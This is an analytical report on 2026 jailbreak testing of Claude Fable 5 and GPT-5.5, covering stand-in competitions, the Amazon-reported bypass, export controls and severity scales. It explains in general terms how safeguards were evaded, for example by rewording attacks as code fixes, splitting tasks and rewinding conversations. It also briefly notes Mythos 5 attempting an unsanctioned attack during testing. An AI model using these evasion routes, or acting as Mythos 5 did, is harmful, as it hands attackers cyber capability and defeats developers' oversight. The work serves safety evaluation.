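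The developers have good reasons for some secrecy. The forbidden questions point to dangerous knowledge, and successful answers may contain it. If a working jailbreak leaks before the developer has blocked it, anyone can copy it. A set of questions is also harder to reuse once attackers can prepare for it. Anthropic's confidentiality terms also cover its classifiers and the models under test, which protects commercial secrets as well as safety. Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

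Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay secret, but they object to permanent secrecy about everything. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model. This is a reason to keep it unpublished but also to tell the other company, which current agreements do not clearly allow. They propose exceptions for governments and affected developers, a public grading scheme with appeals, and permission to describe a finding in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. In the longer run, they want an independent body to receive reports and coordinate fixes, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for ordinary software since 1988.

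Anthropic already allows something close to this for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. Anyone can report such a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The company does not pay for these reports, and it has no equivalent for biological weapons.

Biological testing can nevertheless produce public results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the non-profit's tests of OpenAI's model, which it could access from 26 October, 22 days before release. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so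 a bounty hunter testing the finished product with them would not have seen that one layer was failing. SecureBio published the flaw and the fix on 2 December, about two weeks after release.

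## Claude Fable 5 before release: new safeguards tested on an older model

Before it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic ran two jailbreak competitions at the same time. In one, a small vetted group attacked Fable 5. The other was open to anyone and targeted Claude Opus 4.8, an older public model that Anthropic had fitted with nearly the same new safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in either competition, but about 98% of the attempts were on the older model. Those attempts are evidence about Fable 5 only to the extent that the two models, with their safeguards, resist the same attacks.

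### What the new safeguards had to do

Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos 5, the less guarded version of Fable 5, because it is so good at cyberattacks. In one test described in the system card, a model receives crashes found in an old version of the Firefox browser and tries to turn them into a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Their scores were much closer, at 83.8% and 78.1%, on a test of reproducing known flaws from a description.

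The safeguards are meant to keep this advantage from attackers. Like Anthropic's previous system, they combine a probe with a classifier. If the two together flag an exchange as harmful, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, some of them altered to resemble likely jailbreaks, and then added attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because these make widespread abuse possible. It also accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

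Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. Its direct evidence comes from capability tests in which nobody tried to get around the safeguards. In one exploit-writing test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. For people who try to avoid detection, the conclusion depends on the jailbreak tests.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect. It promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The release relied on a claim about attacker effort, since the launch announcement said the goal was to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that Anthropic could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

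### The design of the test

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, hosted both competitions. In the public one, Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5. Both models had the same classifier, but each needed its own probe, so Anthropic trained one on Opus 4.8 using the same data as for Fable 5's.

The tasks included exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. They ranged from a few steps to a long interaction. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards, not a lack of skill. Participants could write the model's standing instructions, send several prompts per attempt, and use extra tools, including other AI models, but the tested model had to do all the key intellectual work.

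Applied to Fable 5, the argument from earlier models has four steps:

1. People searched the guarded Opus 4.8 hard and found almost nothing.
2. They searched it much as real attackers would search Fable 5.
3. Attacks that fail on the guarded Opus 4.8 also fail on Fable 5.
4. Whatever still gets through is tolerable, given what Fable 5 can do.

### How hard people searched the stand-in

By 5 June, the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. Participants found two task-specific jailbreaks. Both worked on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and needed rewording or extra software made for that one task.

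These figures imply an average of 36 seconds per attempt, which is short for tasks that can involve long interactions. The safeguards may have stopped most attempts early, or participants may have run several at once. Anthropic doesn't give the number of participants, so it is unclear whether the total includes a long effort by one skilled person. A thousand people spending an hour each would not be a substitute for such an effort, which would most closely match Anthropic's stated aim.

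The total is also small compared with earlier contests. In the public demonstration of February 2025, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, participants would find none in 1,000 hours about 76% of the time. The 2026 tasks were different and probably harder to unblock, but finding no universal jailbreak is not enough to show that the new safeguards were stronger than the ones people broke in 2025.

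Anthropic also hired specialists, who mostly tested a version of the stand-in, Opus 4.8 with the new safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox despite the safeguards. It had developed its method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also jailbroke the model on several simpler tasks, using techniques that did not work on other tasks.

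Trajectory Labs then spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this technique the strongest approach for attackers who can see only a model's responses. Trajectory Labs got answers to some individual questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

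Two other companies had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task, and all failed. It noticed that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared, not just to suspicious words. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but could not get the model to complete any of the tasks.

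The Firefox exploit is the most informative of these results. The testers spent five days adapting their attack, which is in line with Anthropic's aim, but they began with a method that already worked on an earlier version, so a newcomer would probably have needed longer. The changes to the safeguards disrupted the attack, but its basic approach still worked once the testers had adapted it. Those changes were probably frequent, because Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. After release, attackers would have more time to work on each version.

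Failures on this task are harder to interpret. Even without safeguards, Opus 4.8 rarely produced a full exploit in Anthropic's own Firefox test. If the testers' version was equally hard, a tester could get past the safeguards and still fail to get an exploit because Opus 4.8 was not capable enough, while Fable 5 might have produced one.

### How the search differed from a real attack

Anthropic lists several limits of the competitions. Unlike paying customers, participants could not use an API, the interface that lets software send requests directly, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation to just before a block and try something else, though Anthropic notes that real attackers can roll back or restart a conversation.

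Both restrictions matter more for long tasks than for single questions. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an attacker has a 90% chance of getting each step past the safeguards. Without rewinding, the chance of finishing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the attacker can return to the last successful step after a block and retry once with the same 90% chance, each step has a 99% chance of success, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real retries are not independent, since a step that fails once will often fail again, but a contest without rewinding can still make safeguards look much stronger than they are.

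Other differences favoured the participants. Unlike real attackers, they did not risk losing an account. The competitions also tested only the immediate blocks, not the slower search for misuse across many conversations. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. This monitoring might stop a patient attacker whom the classifier misses.

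### Tests on Fable 5 itself

Participants in the private competition attacked Claude Fable 5 itself, but the competition was too small to check whether the older model was a fair substitute. They made 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Because the tasks were so difficult, Anthropic continued the competition as hourly paid work to keep people engaged. Anthropic acknowledges that its vetting requirements and the competition's short duration limited the number of attempts.

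If a submission counts as one attempt, the public success rate of 2 in 100,000 implies an average of 0.04 successes in 2,000 submissions. Even if Fable 5 were ten times as easy to jailbreak as the stand-in, all 2,000 submissions would fail about 67% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate against Fable 5, which is 75 times the public rate. The two results are therefore consistent with the systems being equally robust or very different in robustness.

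In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the competitions as an external bug bounty that found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. It did not mention that the public had spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8. The description is accurate for the classifier, which both models shared, but someone who read only the announcement would reasonably assume that the target was Fable 5.

Anthropic's automated attacker had both abilities that contest participants lacked. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, and it could send the target model up to 400 messages, rewinding or restarting whenever the safeguards blocked it. This let it divide a task into smaller requests. With Opus 4.7 as the target, it completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5.

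This is the clearest evidence that Fable 5 was better protected than the models already on sale. It is weaker evidence about the stand-in, because the attacker faced Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards, not the new ones. The fall from 57% to 5% therefore reflects both a new model and new safeguards. Anthropic does not report running the same attacker on the stand-in, which would have separated the two effects. A result near 5% would have suggested that the two guarded models were similar, and a very different result would have been a reason not to rely on the public competition.

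The 5% figure has other limitations. The safeguards may have been better prepared for this attacker than for an unfamiliar one, because Anthropic built the attacker as part of its work to improve the classifiers and trained the classifiers partly on attacks from internal automated red-teamers. The tasks were also simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote computer. Because of this simplicity, Anthropic does not regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, and it says it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks.

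Anthropic later revised the test, according to its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1. It removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, and upgraded the automated grader that checks for false successes. It also set the number of runs at eight per model for more precise results. These changes are a reason to trust the large drop more than the exact percentages, though they don't show that the June figures were wrong.

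Two outside tests of the launch version had different results. A partner that Anthropic does not name sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. The AI Security Institute, whose staff could adapt their attacks, found a weakness that the first test had missed. Within a few hours, they developed a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws.

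The institute then spent about two more days extending its attack to longer tasks. The new jailbreaks sometimes got the model to carry out several harmful steps with its tools, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model. It called the results interim and warned against judging the safeguards' relative strength by the time taken, because its staff had also needed to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

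How this result compares with Anthropic's aim depends on the standard used. The safeguards failed within hours at blocking answers to single questions. They were still preventing a reliable jailbreak for long attacks when the model went on sale, but experts had attacked them for less than the several days Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic's launch announcement says that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. The announcement defines this as a jailbreak that lets people use the model as if it had no safeguards, which is stricter than the system card's requirement of unblocking most or all cyber tasks.

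CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak's depth separately from its breadth. Depth means whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long task using tools. The institute had a shallow jailbreak and was steadily deepening it, so its next few days of work would have been particularly valuable for the release decision. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that sustained collaboration lets outside teams find more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations do. Three days after release, the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak reported by other researchers.

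### What carries over from Opus 4.8

Because Fable 5 had so little direct testing, the public competition is useful mainly if the two guarded models are alike. Anthropic argues that they are because they share a design. It says the probes make the two sets of safeguards similar but not identical, but the probes are only one of the differences.

| Part of the system | Guarded Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Does the test result carry over? |
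|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Shared | Shared | Largely, for exchanges that reach it |
| Probe | Trained on Opus 4.8 | Trained on Fable 5 | Uncertain |
| Refusal training | That of Opus 4.8 | That of Fable 5 | Uncertain |
| Full Firefox exploits without safeguards | 8.8% of trials | 88.4% of trials | No |

The best reason for using a stand-in is that the classifier should classify the same text the same way, whichever model wrote it. If thousands of attempts to disguise a ransomware request fail to get past it on Opus 4.8, most should also fail on Fable 5. The match is still imperfect, because the two models will write different replies to the same request, and one reply may look more suspicious than the other. The final decision to block also depends on the probe's output.

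The probe has more influence than its small size suggests, because the classifier sees only what the probe flags. Let q be the share of harmful exchanges that the probe flags, and c the share of those that the second stage blocks. The share that gets through is then

1 − qc.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the probe flags 99% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 99% of those. About 2% then get through. If the probe on Fable 5 flags only 95%, about 6% get through, even with the same second stage. The difference could equally favour Fable 5, whose activations might make harmful requests easier to recognise. The competition on Opus 4.8 could not show which model's probe works better. Either model's probe may catch attacks that the other's misses. Training both probes on the same data makes them more alike but doesn't guarantee that they miss the same attacks.

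A test of Opus 4.8 also includes that model's own refusal training, so some participants may have got past the classifier only for the model to refuse. Without the extra safeguards, the two models performed similarly on plain harmful requests across 16 subject areas, with Mythos 5 responding harmlessly to 97.1% and Opus 4.8 to 97.5%. But Mythos 5 refused only 0.03% of sensitive requests that a model should answer, while Opus 4.8 refused 0.35%. This makes Mythos 5 more useful to ordinary people, but might also make it more likely to answer a harmful request that looks legitimate. Anthropic did not test that here.

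However, Anthropic (2026) notes in the system card's discussion of harmful requests that Mythos 5 was good at considering a conversation as a whole. When a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, the model refused the later parts because of what the earlier ones amounted to together. If it does the same with cyberattacks, Fable 5 could be harder than Opus 4.8 to trick by splitting up a task within one conversation. But reviewers also found that Mythos 5 sometimes volunteered more technical detail than necessary before a person's purpose was clear.

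A more capable model can also do more with a disguised request. The attacker has to explain less, which leaves less for a classifier to recognise. Trajectory Labs later tested Fable 5.1 directly for about 74 hours and never obtained a complete exploit from that model alone. In ten sessions, however, the testers split tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of these sessions they eventually obtained an exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic's policy allowed the individual requests, and the company expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. That may be right for well-known flaws, but the same approach would be more worrying if the harmless-looking pieces required skills that only the new model had.

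Anthropic could have measured how similar the stand-in was to Fable 5 more directly by trying the jailbreaks that had worked on the stand-in against Fable 5. It had at least three, two from the public competition and the Firefox method from Trajectory Labs. If all three had failed, that would have been modest evidence that the new model was at least as well protected. If they had worked, Anthropic would have learned that the stand-in could expose real weaknesses in the new system. The system card mentions no such attempt. Franco (2026) has since attacked both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with the same automated techniques.

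Testing on a stand-in model is therefore better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If someone fools the shared classifier on Opus 4.8, Anthropic can retrain the classifier before the new model is available to anyone. If nobody does, that is evidence only about the classifier, and the new probe and the new model may still have weaknesses of their own.

### What a successful jailbreak would be worth

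Even if both models were equally hard to jailbreak, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be more dangerous. Suppose a technique gets past the safeguards in one session out of ten on each model. If the Firefox results are typical of what happens after a jailbreak, the attacker would obtain a full exploit in about 0.9% of sessions with Opus 4.8 and 8.8% with Fable 5, roughly ten times as often.

The test tasks could not measure this difference, because Anthropic had deliberately chosen tasks that older models could do. That choice was sensible for testing whether the safeguards block a request, but the most dangerous requests to Fable 5 are those that only a model of its ability can fulfil. In a later explanation of the safeguards, Anthropic says it especially wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot. It is less concerned about flaws those models can also find,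 since fixing them benefits defenders.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 limits what the safeguards need to achieve. An attacker they block can still use Opus 4.8, on which the automated attacker completed more than half of its simple tasks, so the safeguards only deny attackers the additional ability of Fable 5. The two narrow jailbreaks from the public competition would therefore have added little to what was already possible. A reliable jailbreak for long and difficult tasks would have been far more serious, and the institute was still working towards one when Anthropic released the model.

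The results also apply only to the safeguards as Anthropic had set them in early June. Anthropic had made them unusually strict to release the model quickly, and said at launch that it would reduce the number of harmless requests they blocked. Narrowing the safeguards could let through attacks that had failed in the competitions, so Anthropic would then need new tests, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

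## Claude Fable 5 after release: the reported jailbreaks and the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls in response to a reported jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day with a new classifier. The reported technique got Fable 5 to find software flaws, a task its safeguards often blocked but weaker models would do on request. The government treated this as a security failure, while Anthropic said the technique had not reached anything the safeguards were really meant to protect.

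### The first public claim

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 with a method that used several AI agents. The accompanying screenshots covered cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a company spokesperson's reply that some outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. According to the spokesperson, the method wore down the model's conversational refusals, a known weakness of nearly all language models, but did not get past the separate classifiers.

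Refusal training is a safeguard too, so bypassing it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic's case for releasing the model depended mostly on the classifiers, and SecurityWeek's account does not show that they failed. Anthropic said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to obtain dangerous material. Outsiders cannot repeat that review, because only Anthropic has the logs.

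### The Amazon report and the export controls

The report that led to the withdrawal came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them his researchers had used Fable 5 to get information that could help with cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE also linked the order to the UK AI Security Institute's unfinished work on a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic mentions only the Amazon report in its later account.

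On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw the model and he declined. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes,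 and that the company never refused to fix anything. The government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. This may explain why officials acted so quickly, but it is little help in judging how serious the jailbreak was.

### What the technique unlocked

Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, the less guarded version of the model. If that is true, the safeguards failed at their main purpose. The officials gave no example in the Fox Business article, and Amazon declined to discuss details.

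Anthropic describes a much smaller finding. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

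Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read a copy of the findings that Anthropic showed her. Ma (2026) reports in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that she supported Anthropic's view and said defenders need the prompts. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she explains that Fable 5 refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when asked to fix the code, and that some manual steps followed. She said Anthropic was not paying her. Another post by Willison (2026) quotes an expert who argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs.

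Moussouris's account is hard to reconcile with the officials' claim. It also shows why the government might have been worried. The safeguards blocked a request and then allowed a differently worded one that produced much the same information, and an attacker could reword a request as easily as a defender.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not whether the same wording would also have got Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only a model of its ability can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the results it published cover only the flaws in the report. Trying the technique on much harder code would have been a better test of the officials' claim.

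### The safety margin

Anthropic's main defence was that the technique had reached only a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that disguised harmful requests are still likely to be blocked.

Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous each request is from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score 70 or more. A jailbreak disguises a request and lowers its score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks scores of 70 and up, the disguise lets through harmful requests with true scores of up to 89. If it blocks scores of 50 and up, disguised harmful requests are still blocked, because they score at least 50. The disguise then works only on requests with true scores from 50 to 69, which are probably harmless. But the lower threshold also stops honest users from making those requests, and a disguise that lowered scores by 30 points would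 still get some harmful requests through.

Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

In July, Anthropic published a list of four categories of cyber use, which helps to check its claim about the Amazon report:

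- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Anthropic blocks this until it has better ways to identify legitimate users.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
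- **Benign use**, such as debugging and fixing simple flaws.

Most of the Amazon findings belong in the low-risk category. The single demonstration fits less well, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes it as an exploit, and Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. The demonstration was of little use to an attacker if a small, older model could write it too, but it suggests that the technique may have reached slightly beyond the margin, at least on an easy task.

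### The new classifier

Anthropic worked closely with the government to train an improved classifier that blocks the behaviour in the report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and in the rest Anthropic says the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This result covers one technique that Anthropic had studied before training the classifier, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a new variation. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, much as the expert quoted by Willison had warned.

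Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's favourable view of the old safeguards is surprising because it is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. This suggests that the department's own testers did not see the Amazon report as proof of general weakness. But the public has only Anthropic's account of their judgement, without the hours spent testing, the methods or the number of successful attacks.

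### Scoring the report for severity

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been harder to resolve because developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, ranging from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The sum of a jailbreak's scores on four criteria determines its level, which the developer may then raise but not lower.

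Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a score for the Amazon report in these terms, but the public accounts allow a rough attempt:

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes attackers beyond tools they already have | None by Anthropic's account, very large by the officials' |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | More than one flaw, so probably above zero |
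| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill an attack needs | Simple requests, but some manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | High, at least once the press had described it |

The rating depends first on the top row, because under the draft rules a technique with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the technique in the report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would rate at the bottom of the scale. If the officials are right, it would rate near the top, because it was also simple and easy to discover.

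Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the scale's most important rule favours Anthropic's side of it. The rule is still reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, since withdrawing a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It is less suitable for judging whether safeguards work, because a technique can get past a classifier on easy tasks, score zero, and later develop into one that works on hard tasks. The UK institute's jailbreak had begun to develop this way before the release, from single answers to several harmful steps in a row.

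A common scale would also make it easier to compare how different companies are treated. *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Kahn, 2026) reported in July that the jailbreaks of OpenAI's model appeared at least as severe as those that led to the controls on Fable 5.

### What the pre-release tests had predicted

The tests before release had found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one, and the first weeks after release fit that pattern. On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. This is limited confirmation, because the public had been able to attack the model for only three days. Experts kept testing it during the withdrawal, but the many other people who normally try to jailbreak a newly released model no longer had access.

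The tests were less successful at predicting how Fable 5 would handle jailbreaks already in circulation. An outside partner had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks before release, and none had worked. But *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a bounty programme that collects jailbreaks of AI models, found 11 in its existing collection that worked on the first day. The withdrawal cut 0DIN's testing short, so 11 is a minimum. The partner tested only harmful cyber requests, and a different choice of forbidden requests could explain much of the difference in results. Hall's figures also suggest improvement over earlier models, since 91 of the known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

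The main thing the tests missed was the Amazon technique, probably not because they used an older model. That model had the same classifier as Fable 5, so participants in the public competition might have found the same weakness in it. But the competition rewarded them for plainly offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a system. They had little reason to check whether a model that refused to look for flaws would find them while fixing code. Anthropic had tested whether attackers could get the most dangerous help, but the government reacted to a failure at the edge of what the safeguards blocked.

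At launch, Anthropic had published the two narrow jailbreaks from its competition, so it never promised that there would be none. It warned on 12 June that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is a fair description of the effect of applying such a rule consistently, given how often testers find narrow jailbreaks. But some narrow jailbreaks may still be harmful, and a government that had seen only a short demonstration could not easily tell how widely the technique worked.

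### Later tests of Fable 5

The strongest public evidence after the model's return came from FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in any of five areas of risk. The same method also found no universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found 249 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 of Grok 4.5.

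The random attacks allow a rough comparison between Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 1,000 draws, 18 (1.8%) were universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and none were universal jailbreaks of Fable 5, which puts the 95% upper bound on Fable 5's rate at about 0.3%. Fable 5 was clearly better protected against this set of attacks, but all of them were static. Franco, who used automated attacks in June, concluded that even the most tested models remain reliably breakable under sustained pressure.

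The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could have provided stronger evidence by finishing its jailbreak. But its blog has no post on Fable 5's safeguards from June to October 2026. It has posts about Mythos 5's own behaviour, including an unsanctioned attack the model attempted during testing, but that is a different problem from jailbreaking. It is not publicly known whether AISI's technique would have become universal.

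In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5, which is a weaker statement than the one in June. Anthropic's example of critical severity is a jailbreak that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to develop might not qualify, so the September statement doesn't rule one out.

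### What Anthropic retested for Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It again used a probe and a classifier, but this time the outside cyber tests reported in the system card were run on the new model itself. The card's robustness section mentions neither a public competition nor a stand-in model.

| Evidence | For Fable 5 | For Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Run on Fable 5 | Rerun on both models with revised tasks |
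| Trajectory Labs | Mostly on guarded Opus 4.8 | About 74 hours on Fable 5.1 |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours, on a ransomware task | Over 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 |
| Gray Swan | Public and private competitions | Automated attacker on Fable 5.1 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several days on Fable 5 | Reportedly no early access to Mythos 5.1 |
| Biological safeguards | New at launch | Carried over from Fable 5 |

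For cyberattacks, this removes the need to assume two models are alike. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs used the same tasks as before, and neither found a universal jailbreak. The automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. But the new tests involved far fewer people than the public competition, so they are weaker evidence about what a large and varied crowd might find.

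They also lacked the UK institute, one of the most successful attackers from June. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the institute the model before release, although it had given it to similar US organisations. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and ITPro could not establish why it did this time. Its absence makes the lack of a universal jailbreak less reassuring.

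Anthropic relied on the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5, but those safeguards had changed since June. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes updates that made the classifier block far fewer harmless requests, so the June results may not fully apply to the later settings.

Anthropic also repeated its argument, based on capability tests, that the guarded model gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. For this to be true, the safeguards now have to block more, because the unguarded model has become better at attacks. Mythos 5.1 produced a full Firefox exploit in 98.0% of trials, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5.

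The change most relevant to the June dispute was that Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It blocks the search only in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. Fable 5.1 therefore allows much of what the Amazon researchers had obtained by rewording their requests less than three months earlier. One possible reason is that blocking the search would have denied attackers little. In Anthropic's tests on one set of open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials and the more widely available Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 was better at exploiting vulnerabilities, reaching the highest grade on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5.

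The policy change also makes jailbreak counts from the two releases hard to compare. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic discounted one because the model had only found and patched a flaw, which the new policy allowed. Under the June policy, the same transcript might have counted as a jailbreak.

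## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: testing the release candidate itself

A developer can let outsiders attack a new model before release, which avoids having to infer its robustness from tests of an older model. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and for GPT-5.6 in July. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of both models' cyber safeguards, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response and released the models. But OpenAI kept changing the safeguards after outsiders had attacked them, so it still had to assume that the version it released resembled the versions outsiders had tested.

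### The six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 had two layers of cyber safeguards on top of its refusal training. A fast classifier sent conversations about cybersecurity to a "safety reasoner", a language model that compared each response with a list of threats and blocked the most dangerous kinds. OpenAI particularly wanted to stop people outside its programme for vetted defenders from using the model to search for vulnerabilities at scale or chain exploits.

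The institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. The success was predictable, because Davies had reported in December 2025 that his team at the institute had jailbroken every system it tested. The time it took is more informative, because a criminal group could easily spend six hours on an attack, although few groups have the institute's experience.

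OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The version it gave the institute to check had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the problem or why the institute did not get a corrected version before the release.

Some evidence about the final version came from other red-teamers, whom OpenAI had hired to attack the cyber safeguards during development. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. However, OpenAI already knew about these attacks, and safeguards that recognised only those attacks would also pass the test.

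Similar campaigns on biological misuse were more reassuring. Experts who kept trying could get past the model's own refusals, but the safety reasoner caught the jailbreaks that mattered most. Here the layers failed on different inputs, as defence in depth requires, whereas the institute's cyber jailbreak got through all of them.

### What testers found in GPT-5.6

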